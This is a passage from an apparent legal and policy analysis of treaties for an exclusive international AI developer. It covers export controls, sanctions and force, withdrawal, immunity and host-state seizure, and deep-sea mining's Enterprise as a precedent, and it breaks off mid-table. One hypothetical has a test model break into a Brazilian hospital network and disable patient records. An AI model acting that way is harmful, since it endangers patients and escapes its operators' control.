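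Denying chips to states that stay outside or break the agreement is the most useful instrument short of force, because each exporter can do it under its own export-control law without the buyer's consent. It needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

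But exporters cannot take back chips they have already sold. Belfield also accepts that export controls encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and rival chip industries. In 2024, he reported that a Chinese supply chain independent of foreign technology was years if not decades away. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that China was already making some notable AI chips of its own. Unlike refusing a sale, the third phase requires on-chip metering and enforcement, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need.

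The MIRI agreement goes further, in that its members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which would include the processors in most phones. Scher and colleagues say members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. Members would need the Executive Council's consensus to sell chipmaking machines even to each other, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

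### Excluding a country from AI trade

Under Forethought's draft treaty, countries not in good standing are "cut out of any AI-related trade". If AI helps to design or make most goods, this would be close to a general embargo, and members would lose customers and suppliers too. The draft does not explain how the exclusion would fit with members' existing trade obligations.

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans and require each member to treat the others alike. An exception covers essential security interests, but only in certain cases, such as trade in military supplies or an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Governments could defend a ban on selling AI chips fairly well under this exception, but would struggle to defend a ban on AI-designed furniture. The immediate legal risk is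 modest, and retaliation by the excluded country is a bigger worry. A government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked judges since 2019.

### Sabotage and military force

The MIRI agreement would let its members take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. A member that did so would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

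Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a weak basis, because the article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Lawyers who accept that a state may strike first generally require an attack on that state to be imminent. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. An AI treaty could not create a wider right, because the Charter overrides other treaties.

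Members would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would not have promised this and could fight back. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but they do not show that doing so is legal or that any government would try it against a nuclear power.

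### If South Korea refused

South Korea would be a difficult opponent if it declined to join Intelsat for AGI and decided to train its own model above 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and two of these, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Samsung also makes advanced processors, though it relies on Dutch machines and American design software.

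| Instrument | Does it work without South Korea's cooperation? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good standing | No | South Korea must want the benefits and admit inspectors |
| Refusing to sell finished AI chips | Yes, for new chips | It keeps those it has, and Samsung could make others |
| Withholding machines, materials and software | Yes | Existing factories keep running for a time |
| Excluding it from AI trade | Only in part | Members' own chips need Korean memory |
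| Security Council order | Yes, in law | China or Russia could veto it |
| Sabotage or attack | Yes | Probably illegal, and the United States has troops there |

With 100,000 H100s already installed, South Korea would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so sanctions would have to work within that time. In 2019, Japan tried a mild form of sanction by restricting exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A joint cut-off by every supplier would do far more damage, but South Korea could respond by withholding memory chips from the project's chipmakers. The members would do better to negotiate, and MacAskill recognises this in his plan by making South Korea a founder.

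### Withdrawal and what a leaver keeps

A member might also leave. The MIRI agreement would let a country withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. He worries that an outsider might buy enough chips to match the leading members, who would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could bind them until the outsider had caught up.

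Finke's period is meant to let members respond to an outsider, whereas the 12 months proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to give the remaining members time to deal with the one that is leaving. During those 12 months, the departing member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. A government that was leaving because a rival had overtaken it would probably ignore the notice period rather than give up this hardware, and the other members would be left with sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger physical measures, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

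Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention rule that Finke quotes, a state can withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state could instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. This seems doubtful, because the change must be one the parties did not foresee, and parties that agree on rules for non-members have plainly foreseen rivals.

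A founder that left Intelsat for AGI would keep its part of the key to the model weights. It could not decrypt the weights alone, but decryption would still require six parts, so any three of the eight remaining founders could block access, down from four before. The project should therefore issue new key parts whenever a founder leaves, and destroy every copy of the weights that the old parts could unlock. Data centres on the departing founder's territory would be harder to recover if its government seized them.

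Nobody can take back what a departing country's scientists have learned. The If Anyone Builds It draft suggests tracking the employment and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted research, but a country that has left could refuse to cooperate. Limiting each scientist's access to only part of the laboratory's work would reduce the knowledge they could take with them, but it would also hinder the research somewhat.

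### Cheating without leaving

A member that cheats in secret gives no notice, so the others need to discover the breach while they can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries that have both paused frontier development. The follower starts six months behind and can advance through its own research or by copying the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

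Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so the follower copies roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If it breaks the pause at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring closely enough to deter cheating becomes more expensive as this catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

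These figures follow from assumptions and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible and supports limiting the number of chips as well as their use. The MIRI agreement would let its Executive Council cap annual chip production for this reason. An exclusive developer would change the model. If the developer kept advancing, a cheating state would have further to go to catch up, but scientists returning home from a shared laboratory could make copying faster.

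### A member whose enforcement others cannot trust

A government may also sign in good faith and fail to control its own companies. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough from politicians to shut down projects and dissolve companies. This approach fits China badly because its regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns, strictly at some times and loosely at others.

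Local officials are another problem because they benefit from the growth and prestige of local companies. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province could similarly protect a leading AI company by delaying inspections or helping it prepare its safety reports. Other members would then find it hard to tell whether Beijing had ordered the breach or knew nothing about it.

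An AI treaty could require competent, verifiable enforcement without requiring regulators to be politically independent. IAEA inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear industry alongside two national agencies, neither of which is independent of the Communist Party. International staff could offer local AI regulators equipment and training, which would also give those staff access to the data centres. If the Chinese government wanted the rules enforced, it could use central inspection teams and the Party committees in many technology companies.

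China may become less interested in complying as its own chips improve and it has less to lose from sanctions. It also has reason to distrust the United States, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's AI rules on the first day in office.

### Whether benefits would prevent defection

MacAskill proposes ensuring that countries outside the project gain from it, so that they have less reason to steal models, race or neglect safety. The Montreal Protocol offers some support for this approach. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, only after richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch to safer chemicals. But both countries also faced the trade ban, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. Giving up a refrigerant is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up frontier AI.

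North Korea is a less encouraging case. In 1994, the United States promised it two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The reactors were years behind schedule by then, so the lesson may be as much that benefits must arrive on time as that offering them doesn't work.

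Gan's model suggests that benefits would do the most good if they went to the country that gains least from cooperation, because cooperation lasts only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than that country gains. Forethought's formula gives the most per person to tiny states that could never build a rival. Larger payments to the few countries capable of building one would do more to protect the monopoly, but they would also reward other countries for acquiring the same ability.

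## Legal personality, immunities and the host state

The host state is the member best placed to take over an exclusive developer, because the computers, the weights and most of the staff would be on its territory. International organisations usually have legal personality, which lets them own property and make claims in their own name, and immunity, which protects them from the host's courts and police. Immunity would also apply when the developer was at fault, so a treaty that protected it well from its host could leave nobody able to inspect it or make it pay for an accident.

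### What legal personality would let the developer do

Legal personality would let the developer own its weights and chips, sign contracts with chipmakers and sue anyone who stole from it. Without it, the members would own everything jointly. Until 1973, the members of the original Intelsat each owned a share of its satellites, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system for them. Joint ownership would be riskier for AI, because a host that owned half of the weights could plausibly claim a right to use them.

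Founding treaties normally establish an organisation's legal personality in a sentence or two. The European Space Agency's convention, for example, gives the agency legal personality, including the capacity to make contracts, own property and take part in lawsuits. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no such clause for MAGIC. Forethought's draft treaty has none either, although it gives the organisation ownership of its models.

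If a treaty does not say whether an organisation has legal personality, lawyers turn to the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After assassins killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a responsible state. The UN Charter did not expressly give the UN legal personality, but the judges inferred it from the tasks that members had given the UN, which it could not carry out if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries.

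The UN could therefore claim for damage to its staff, property and assets. But the International Court of Justice added that the organisation was not a "super-state", and that its rights depended on its purposes and functions. By the same reasoning, an international AI developer could probably bring a claim against a member state that stole its model weights. However, there might be no international tribunal able to hear the claim, because such tribunals can hear a case against a state only if that state consents.

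The opinion is less helpful against states outside the organisation. The judges held that non-members had to accept the UN's legal personality because its fifty founders represented "the vast majority" of the international community. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would not represent such a majority. A non-member might therefore refuse to recognise the organisation, which would be a problem if someone stole the model weights and took them to that state.

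A host state can give an international organisation legal personality under domestic law, which courts in non-member states can then recognise. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the Arab Monetary Fund sue a former director-general whom it accused of embezzlement. Britain was not a member of the fund, but the court recognised it because its host, the United Arab Emirates, had given it personality under domestic law. Each country hosting part of an international AI developer should also give it personality under domestic law.

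Legal personality would not let the developer punish anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues want scientists who leak MAGIC's secrets to face penalties that include imprisonment, but MAGIC would have no criminal courts. The 1957 Euratom treaty, which created a European atomic energy organisation, deals with this by requiring each member to treat a leak of protected information as a breach of its own secrecy laws. MAGIC would need a similar clause, and each member would have to be willing to prosecute people who had leaked secrets to its own government.

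### What immunity protects

Immunity from suit stops a national court from hearing a case against an organisation, and immunity from execution stops a creditor from seizing its assets. Inviolability keeps officials from entering the organisation's premises or reading its archives without permission. An AI developer's archives would presumably include its training logs and incident reports.

The usual test for immunity is functional necessity, which means that an organisation should have only the protection it needs to do its job. An AI developer clearly needs immunity from searches, since a host state could use a tax inspection to copy the weights. It has a much weaker case for immunity when a hospital sues over computers its model has damaged, because AI companies do similar work without immunity from such claims.

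The test is also weak in practice because the organisation usually decides whether to waive its own immunity. ESA's council, for example, must waive immunity when keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests, but the council itself decides whether those conditions are met.

An international organization's immunity can leave the people it harms without compensation, as happened in Haiti. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' compensation claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune. The UN's agreement with Haiti had provided for a claims commission, but nobody set it up.

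### How courts have limited immunity

European judges have asked whether people can take their claims elsewhere when an international organisation is immune from suit. *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1999, concerned two British programmers who had worked at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt since 1977 on contracts with outside firms. When the contracts ended in 1990, the two men sued ESA, arguing that German law had made them its employees. The German courts refused to hear the case because ESA was immune.

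The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the men's right to a court. A material factor was whether they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges thought they did, because the men could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out.

An AI developer with no claims tribunal would risk losing its immunity in European courts, though the risk is smaller than it looks. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the UN's immunity in a case brought by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who had no other way to sue it. That case concerned peacekeeping under the Security Council's authority, so a court might be less willing to grant immunity to a laboratory.

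The United States has taken a different approach, in which immunity depends on what the organisation was doing. Villagers and others from Gujarat, in India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, over pollution from a coal power station it had helped to fund. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that under American law international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, rather than the nearly absolute immunity that lower courts had given them. Foreign governments can be liable in American courts for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

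The villagers still lost their case. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found that the "gravamen", or core, of their complaint was in India, where the power station operated, and not in Washington, where the IFC had approved and supervised the loan. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

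The villagers had also relied on a clause in the IFC's founding agreement under which "actions may be brought" against it. The D.C. Circuit had held that this did not waive immunity for claims like theirs. An AI treaty should therefore name the kinds of claim it allows. If the treaty granted more immunity than the Supreme Court's general rule, the treaty would prevail. Freshfields' *Supreme Court limits immunity of international organizations* (2019) points out that the ruling does not affect immunities in an organisation's own charter.

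Winning a lawsuit against the organisation is little use if it has no money. The International Tin Council, which bought and sold tin to stabilise the price, ran out of money in October 1985, owing brokers and banks hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued its members, including the British government, and lost in the House of Lords in 1989. The judges held that the Council was a legal person separate from its members, and that British courts could not enforce a treaty that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. The members eventually paid £182.5 million in a settlement, much less than the creditors had claimed.

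Chipmakers selling to an AI developer would know this history and could demand government guarantees before delivery. Accident victims could not negotiate protection in advance, so the treaty has to provide it.

### ITER and CERN

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that an international organisation can have immunity and still answer to a safety regulator. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their 2006 agreement requires ITER to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. The French nuclear safety authority inspects the site and set a point in construction beyond which ITER needed its approval to continue.

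In January 2022 the authority refused that approval, which stopped ITER from welding together the sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. The welds would have been very hard to undo. The authority had doubts about the radiation shielding, about whether the building's foundations could bear the weight of more shielding, and about sections whose edges did not fit properly. ITER later removed an installed section for repair.

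France's nuclear regulator delayed a project backed by seven powerful members, including the EU, to which France belongs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants outside control over an exclusive AI developer. But France has dozens of nuclear power reactors, and its regulator has long experience of them. Singapore has no law on AI training runs, so a treaty that simply required MAGIC to obey Singapore's AI safety law would not restrict its training runs.

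The ITER model also gives the host government a lawful way to stop the project. A host with its own AI ambitions could delay the developer's training runs on safety grounds while the host's engineers caught up. Such a delay would matter little for a fusion experiment, which has no military rival to fall behind.

France and Switzerland share the host state's power over CERN. Its largest accelerator runs in a 27-kilometre tunnel under their border, and CERN has a separate status agreement with each country. In 2010 all three signed a further agreement covering radiation and safety on both sides of the border. CERN writes its own safety rules, and French and Swiss officials jointly review how it applies them. Neither host can impose its own rules on the whole accelerator, and CERN has more control over its safety rules than ITER has.

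An AI developer would do best with a mix of the two models. An international safety agency would set the rules, and the developer would need its approval for each dangerous step, as in ITER. The host could order a short emergency halt, after which the agency would decide whether work could resume. Neither the agency's inspectors nor the host's should be able to take a copy of the weights.

People who distrusted all of these officials could still try to sue their own governments. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the government to act against CERN's experiments because she feared they would create black holes and destroy the Earth. She had not coherently explained how this would happen. Opponents of an AI laboratory could cite many more scientists, but they would still be asking judges to overrule a government's assessment of a technical risk.

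### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose MAGIC is testing a model in Singapore on a machine that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake. The model breaks into a hospital network in Brazil and disables the patient records, so surgeons have to cancel operations. The cost could be large. The British government estimated that WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through hospitals and other organisations in 2017, cost the National Health Service £92 million.

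Brazilian police could examine the hospital's computers and perhaps trace the attack to Singapore. The evidence of what the model was doing and who had connected the machine would be in MAGIC's archives. Singapore's police could not enter without the director's permission, so MAGIC would be investigating itself. There might not be a suspect, because hacking laws generally require intent and nobody at MAGIC intended the break-in.

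Air accident investigations are a better model. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can send representatives. An AI treaty could have the international safety agency lead and let Brazil appoint an investigator with security clearance. MAGIC would have to preserve its logs and the exact version of the model, and stop similar tests until the investigators knew the cause.

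Whether the hospital could sue would depend heavily on where it was:

| Location of the hospital | Could a local court hear the claim? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, the host | Only if MAGIC waived its immunity | The agreement between MAGIC and its host |
| A European member state | Perhaps, if MAGIC offered no reasonable alternative | The court's acceptance of UN immunity in the Srebrenica case |
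| The United States, if the treaty is silent on immunity | Perhaps, if testing the model counts as commercial | MAGIC's monopoly |
| Brazil, if it has joined | Only if MAGIC waived its immunity | The founding treaty |
| Brazil, if it has not joined | Probably | Collecting the money, since MAGIC's assets are abroad |

The American exception covers acts abroad that are connected with commercial activity and have "a direct effect in the United States". That part of the law was not at issue in the Indian case. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by asking whether private companies do the same sort of thing in a market. Companies routinely test AI models, but under the moratorium none could lawfully test one this advanced. MAGIC could argue that its testing was something only governments can authorise, in which case its monopoly would strengthen its immunity.

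CM Trade Law's *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (2019) suggests that a separate exception, for torts (wrongs such as negligence), might also allow suits against international organisations. A suit against the proposed developer under that exception would probably fail. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit refused to let a man in Maryland sue Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

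The hospital could sue more easily under Intelsat for AGI, which would hire a private company to build its models. In 2021 another American appeals court ruled that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, could not claim a foreign government's immunity for hacking on behalf of governments. A contractor for an international organisation would probably also lack immunity unless the treaty protected it.

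Brazil could also take up the hospital's case, but it could not sue MAGIC at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. ESA's rules let any member state seek arbitration of a dispute over damage caused by the agency, but a similar clause for MAGIC would not help Brazil if it had not joined.

The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects is the best precedent for deciding who pays. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not negligent. If an international organisation has accepted the convention, claimants go to the organisation first. If it does not pay the sum due within six months, they can demand the money from any members that are parties to the convention.

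Liability without fault suits AI because a hospital could hardly prove negligence inside a secret laboratory. The members' backup liability would give victims the claim against member states that the Tin Council's creditors lacked, and would give every member government a financial reason to care about the laboratory's safety. But only states can present claims under the space convention, so MAGIC's treaty should also let the hospital and its patients go directly to an independent tribunal, whether or not their country has joined. The members should pay into a compensation fund before testing starts, since MAGIC might have no revenue for years.

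The tribunal would need security-cleared experts who could read the logs without publishing them. MAGIC's lawyers might object to the cost and to giving more people access to secrets. But offering claimants a fair hearing would be the easiest way to persuade European courts to respect the laboratory's immunity.

### If the host seizes the data centres

Inviolability would make it unlawful for a host state to seize the developer's data centres, but would not physically prevent a seizure. In the United States, a 1945 act protects the property of designated international organisations from search and confiscation, whoever holds it, so the protection would cover weights on a contractor's computers. But the act also lets the president withdraw these protections by executive order. To avoid this, Intelsat for AGI would need its immunities in the treaty itself, and even then Congress could override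 them in American law with a later statute.

In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration under its agreement with the UN. The mission stayed open because an American judge decided that the law did not apply to it.

An AI developer outside the UN system could not request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, so its host state should agree to binding arbitration from the start. A ruling against the host might help justify sanctions, but it would probably come months after the host had begun using the models.

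A host could also put pressure on the developer without touching its property. It could deny visas to foreign researchers, delay permits for power lines or call up the contractor's American engineers for a national project. When the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, but a developer cannot move its data centres in the same way.

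These dangers are the main argument for a neutral site. Singapore depends on trade with most of MAGIC's likely members and could not easily withstand their sanctions, so it would be less likely than the United States to keep what it had seized. But it would also be less able to protect the site from a larger country. Electricity is another constraint, since a million H100s with their cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 1.4 gigawatts, about the total capacity of Singapore's data centres in 2024.

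Spreading the chips across several countries would limit what any one host could gain by seizing them. MacAskill's plan puts half of them in the United States. If the US government seized that half, a training run that takes the whole project three months would take it six, and the other founders could work equally fast if they stayed united. If no host had more than a quarter, the run would take the seizing government a year, and the rest of the project would have three times its computing power. But the United States would be less likely to join on those terms.

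Distribution does much less to protect a finished model. A government with a quarter of the chips and a copy of the weights could run the model immediately, though for fewer users. MacAskill's split keys would not prevent this once the founders had unlocked the model for daily use.

The developer could reduce this risk by running the first half of a model's layers in one country and the second half in another, so that neither site ever held all the weights. Each word fragment the model wrote would then require a signal to travel between the sites and back. Between London and New York, the round trip takes about 70 milliseconds, which limits each conversation to about 14 fragments a second. That is fast enough for a person reading the answers but would seriously handicap AI systems doing research, so the staff would be under constant pressure to put the whole model in one place.

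## The Enterprise of the International Seabed Authority as a precedent

A treaty can give an international developer legal personality, immunities and a reserved field of work without giving it the means to do that work, as happened with the Enterprise. Governments designed the Enterprise to mine the deep ocean floor on behalf of every country and adopted its statute in 1982. As of 2026, it has two staff members and does not operate a mine.

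The Enterprise was meant to collect polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. The seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction makes up about 54% of the world's ocean area, according to *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie.

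The Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) calls this seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over any of it, and members may not recognise such a claim. The rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf and must share the financial benefits equitably.

### From sole miner to parallel system

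Common ownership left open who would do the mining, and governments argued about this for much of the 1970s. Developing countries wanted the Authority to do all of it through its own operator, which could hire companies on terms it set. They had no companies able to work at such depths, and some, such as Zambia and Zaire, depended on exporting the same metals from mines on land. Industrial countries, which did have such companies, wanted the Authority to license any qualified applicant, so that their miners would not need a competitor's permission.

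In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed letting both the international operator and companies mine. He offered to help the operator with money and technology if companies were guaranteed access. The Convention adopted this compromise, known as the parallel system. The Enterprise may mine, and so may states and the companies they sponsor, under contract with the Authority. The Enterprise therefore never held the monopoly that developing countries had first wanted.

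Under the parallel system, a company that wants a contract must find an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose one part, which it reserves for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company gets the other. Because the company doesn't know which part it will keep, it has good reason to make them equal. The Enterprise also gets its prospecting done by a competitor. If the Enterprise does not want a reserved site, a developing country or a company sponsored by one may apply for it.

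Under the 1982 text, members would also finance the Enterprise's first mine by lending half the cost without interest and guaranteeing commercial loans for the other half, each in proportion to its share of the UN budget. The United States paid 25% of that budget, so if it had joined, a $1 billion mine would have required it to lend $125 million and guarantee another $125 million. To protect mines on land, the text also limited nickel production from the seabed and reserved 38,000 tonnes of the permitted amount for the Enterprise.

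Under the annex on mining contracts in the United Nations convention, the Enterprise could obtain technology from its competitors. Each contractor had to promise to license its equipment and know-how to the Enterprise at a fair commercial price if the Enterprise could not buy anything as good on the open market. If another firm owned the technology, the contractor could not use it without the same promise from that firm. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

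Contractors had reason to complain, since they would be equipping a rival that had interest-free loans. But the negotiators understood that the right to mine a site was worth little to an operator without ships, machines or money.

### What the 1994 Agreement removed

The United States voted against the Convention in 1982. The Reagan administration objected to the compulsory licensing of technology, the production limits and the risk of being outvoted. Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan passed similar laws.

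By November 1993, enough countries had ratified the Convention to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. So the Enterprise was about to start work without most of the governments that were supposed to fund it. To persuade those governments to join, negotiators drew up the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict.

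The Agreement cancelled members' duty to fund a first mine, and they no longer have to finance any of the Enterprise's operations. It also cancelled compulsory licensing, so the Enterprise now has to buy technology on the open market or get it from a partner. If that fails, the Authority can only ask contractors and their governments to help. The Agreement also removed the production limits, and with them the Enterprise's share of nickel output.

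The Enterprise also lost its independence at the start. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions for now, and the Enterprise's first mining operations must be joint ventures. The Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, considers independence only when it receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise or approves somebody else's plan to mine. It must then make the Enterprise independent if joint ventures accord with "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither treaty defines.

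The Enterprise kept its claim to the reserved sites, though the company that gave up a site now has first refusal on any joint venture there.

Other changes gave industrial countries more power. One Council seat is open to the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, the United States. That seat is in a group of four for major consumers of the metals, and any three members of the group can block most important decisions.

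In the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records* (1994), Australia's delegate predicts that the Agreement will create the conditions for universal participation. It came close to doing so, and Germany, France, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. The other members therefore gave up the Enterprise's money and technology without gaining the country whose objections had done most to bring about the change.

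### Three decades inside the secretariat

Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise in 2012, and the Polish government proposed one in 2018, but neither led to mining. In April 2023 the International Seabed Authority (2023) published a Council decision to create a separate post of interim Director-General for the Enterprise.

The Director-General's latest *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (International Seabed Authority, 2026) describes an office consisting of the Director-General and one research assistant. In September 2025 the Director-General showed a draft joint-venture agreement to mining contractors in Goa. Talks are under way with an unnamed organisation that might also transport, process and sell the minerals. In any such venture, the partner would supply the capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, while the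 Enterprise would mainly supply reserved sites.

Potential partners keep objecting that they don't know what rules they would mine under. The Authority has worked on these rules, called the mining code, since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish the code in July 2026 and will resume negotiations in March 2027. Members still disagree about how to share the profits and whether the code should cover only nodules or other deposits too. Forty-five countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, mainly because of the damage it could do to marine life.

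The Enterprise cannot become independent until someone applies for a joint venture with it or gets permission to mine, and potential partners are reluctant to commit before the mining code exists.

Meanwhile, others are using the reserved sites. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores some of them through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In September 2025 another company, Impossible Metals Bahrain, applied to explore reserved areas. The day after the Authority's secretary-general received notice of the application, the Director-General reported having no objection. The rules allow this, and the Enterprise, a two-person office, could hardly claim that it was about to mine the area itself. But it has little else to offer a partner, so each site it gives up weakens its bargaining position.

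### The American licences

Under the 1994 Agreement, if a member government says that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to complete the mining rules. After that, it must consider the application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru gave such notice in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. When the Authority's meeting in the summer of 2024 ended without agreement on the rules, the Associated Press' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining* (2024) reported that a Canadian company was likely to be the first to apply.

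The Metals Company went to the United States instead. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 act, and within days the company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA. The American government holds that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a country that has not joined the Convention keeps that freedom. Mongabay notes that the act is valid American law but its legality under international law is disputed. The Convention's members have promised not to recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside its rules.

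The American application first sought to mine about 25,000 square kilometres, but a new version filed in early 2026 covers about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In April, NOAA found this version fully compliant with the act. In May, it certified an application to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only allows the environmental review to begin, although Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) calls it a licence in its headline. In June, a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an earlier stage of the process, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

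Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application by The Metals Company. They say the agency failed to publish documents the act requires, including studies of environmental effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on its application for an exploration licence and a mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

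The Authority has responded cautiously. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company was complying with its existing exploration contracts, which cover many of the same areas. The company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in mid-2026, complaining that the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal ruled that the inquiry could continue but that the Authority had to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process.

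That same month, the Council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's contract by five years. It had limited room to refuse, because the 1994 Agreement requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons outside its control. The missing code is arguably such a reason. Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent". The extension leaves the company in a strong position, since it has exclusive exploration rights from the Authority while it seeks permission from the United States to mine many of the same areas.

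The Enterprise could lose the most from applications made outside the Convention. The International Seabed Authority reports that these applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the Enterprise's reserved areas, an area roughly the size of Austria. The Director-General calls this a "very serious concern" but can only warn the Council.

### Comparison with an exclusive AI developer

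The table compares the Enterprise with the two AI designs that differ most in how they would get their technology.

| | Enterprise in 2026 | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
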